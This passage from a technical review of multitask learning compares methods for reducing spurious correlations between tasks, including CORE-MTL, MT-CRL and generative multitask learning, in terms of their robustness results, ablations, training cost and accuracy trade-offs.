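On blurred, foggy, noisy or low-contrast street images, CORE-MTL's segmentation score averaged 0.610, compared with 0.583 for plain joint training. The improvement was largest in fog (0.517 compared with 0.457). These image changes don't affect how the tasks' labels correlate, so we can't tell from these results whether CORE-MTL removes a shortcut between tasks. We also can't tell whether it restores the accuracy lost in joint training, because no single-task networks were tested on these images.

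Wu and colleagues also measured how much each stream changes when an image's appearance changes. When they took the new appearance from the other dataset, the residual stream changed 3.28 times as much as the semantic stream. Hu and colleagues' remedy lacks this kind of measurement. Wu and colleagues' result shows that the two streams have different roles, but the semantic stream still changed, and the test concerns an image's appearance rather than another task's features.

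The ablations, which remove or vary one part of the method at a time, are only partly consistent with the explanation behind the method. On NYU-v2, adding only the second stream lowered the absolute depth error from 0.442 to 0.381, and the complete method lowered it to 0.354. The second stream therefore achieved about 70% of the full reduction without the decoder, the dependence penalty or stream swapping. Segmentation improved more evenly as each part was added, from 0.525 to 0.569.

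In the transfer from GTA5 to real streets, the network got its best segmentation score, 0.580, with the penalty on dependence switched off. If dependence between the streams were causing the errors, removing this penalty should have lowered the score. Swapping the residual streams seemed to help at a moderate strength, raising the score from 0.530 to 0.566, but a much stronger setting lowered it to 0.521. However, apparently identical settings gave scores of 0.544, 0.573 and 0.566 in different experiments, so differences of two or three hundredths may be due to chance.

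### What do the remedies cost?

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add and in what a researcher has to know beforehand. Chai and colleagues timed MT-CRL and their own method on NYU-v2.

| Remedy | Added training time over plain joint training | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-CRL | 45% on NYU-v2 | Validation data in which the label correlation differs |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of heads | 13% on NYU-v2 | A sound choice of which tasks to disregard |
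| Generative multitask learning | None | An estimate of how much the label mix will change |
| CORE-MTL | About 220% on CelebA with 40 tasks | A decoder during training |

CORE-MTL's training time hardly rises with the number of tasks. On CelebA, each pass through the data took 297 seconds with 10 tasks and 300 seconds with 40, while PCGrad took 690 and 2,806 seconds. With 40 tasks, CORE-MTL's average accuracy was 91.77%, compared with 91.52% for plain joint training, which took 94 seconds per pass. The decoder isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow down predictions.

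Generative multitask learning requires no extra training, but it becomes difficult with many labels. Taskonomy's 100 object classes and 64 scene classes make 6,400 possible pairs, and 40 yes-or-no attributes make about a trillion combinations. The rule fails for combinations that never occur in training, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Makino and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number to every count.

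That number can matter a great deal. In Multi-MNIST, 60 digit pairs have 10,000 training images each and the other 40 have none. If the rule were applied with α = 1 and 1 were added to every count, the network would predict a familiar pair only if it assigned that pair at least 10,001 times the probability of every unfamiliar one. This would help on Multi-MNIST's own test set, which consists entirely of unfamiliar pairs, but would greatly reduce accuracy on data like the training set.

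Every remedy that makes a network ignore a predictive feature lowers accuracy if the correlation persists. In the cow example, following the outline instead of the grass lowers accuracy by 6 points if m stays at 0.9 and raises it by 30 if the correlation disappears. If those are the only two possibilities, following the outline raises accuracy on average when the chance of the correlation disappearing is more than one in six.

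Makino and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where raising α made the networks more robust to shifts but less accurate on data like the training set. When the future mix of labels is unknown, they suggest setting a limit on the acceptable loss of validation accuracy and choosing the largest α that stays within it. When the future mix is known, their rule can add its logarithm to the score. Ignoring grass would then discard useful information, even after a complete reversal. At m = 0.1, a predictor that knew the new correlation could treat grass as evidence against a cow and get 86% right again.

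Some correlations between tasks will hold wherever people use the network, such as the link between object type and depth on real streets. A depth head that has learned to ignore object type loses useful information in these cases without any benefit.
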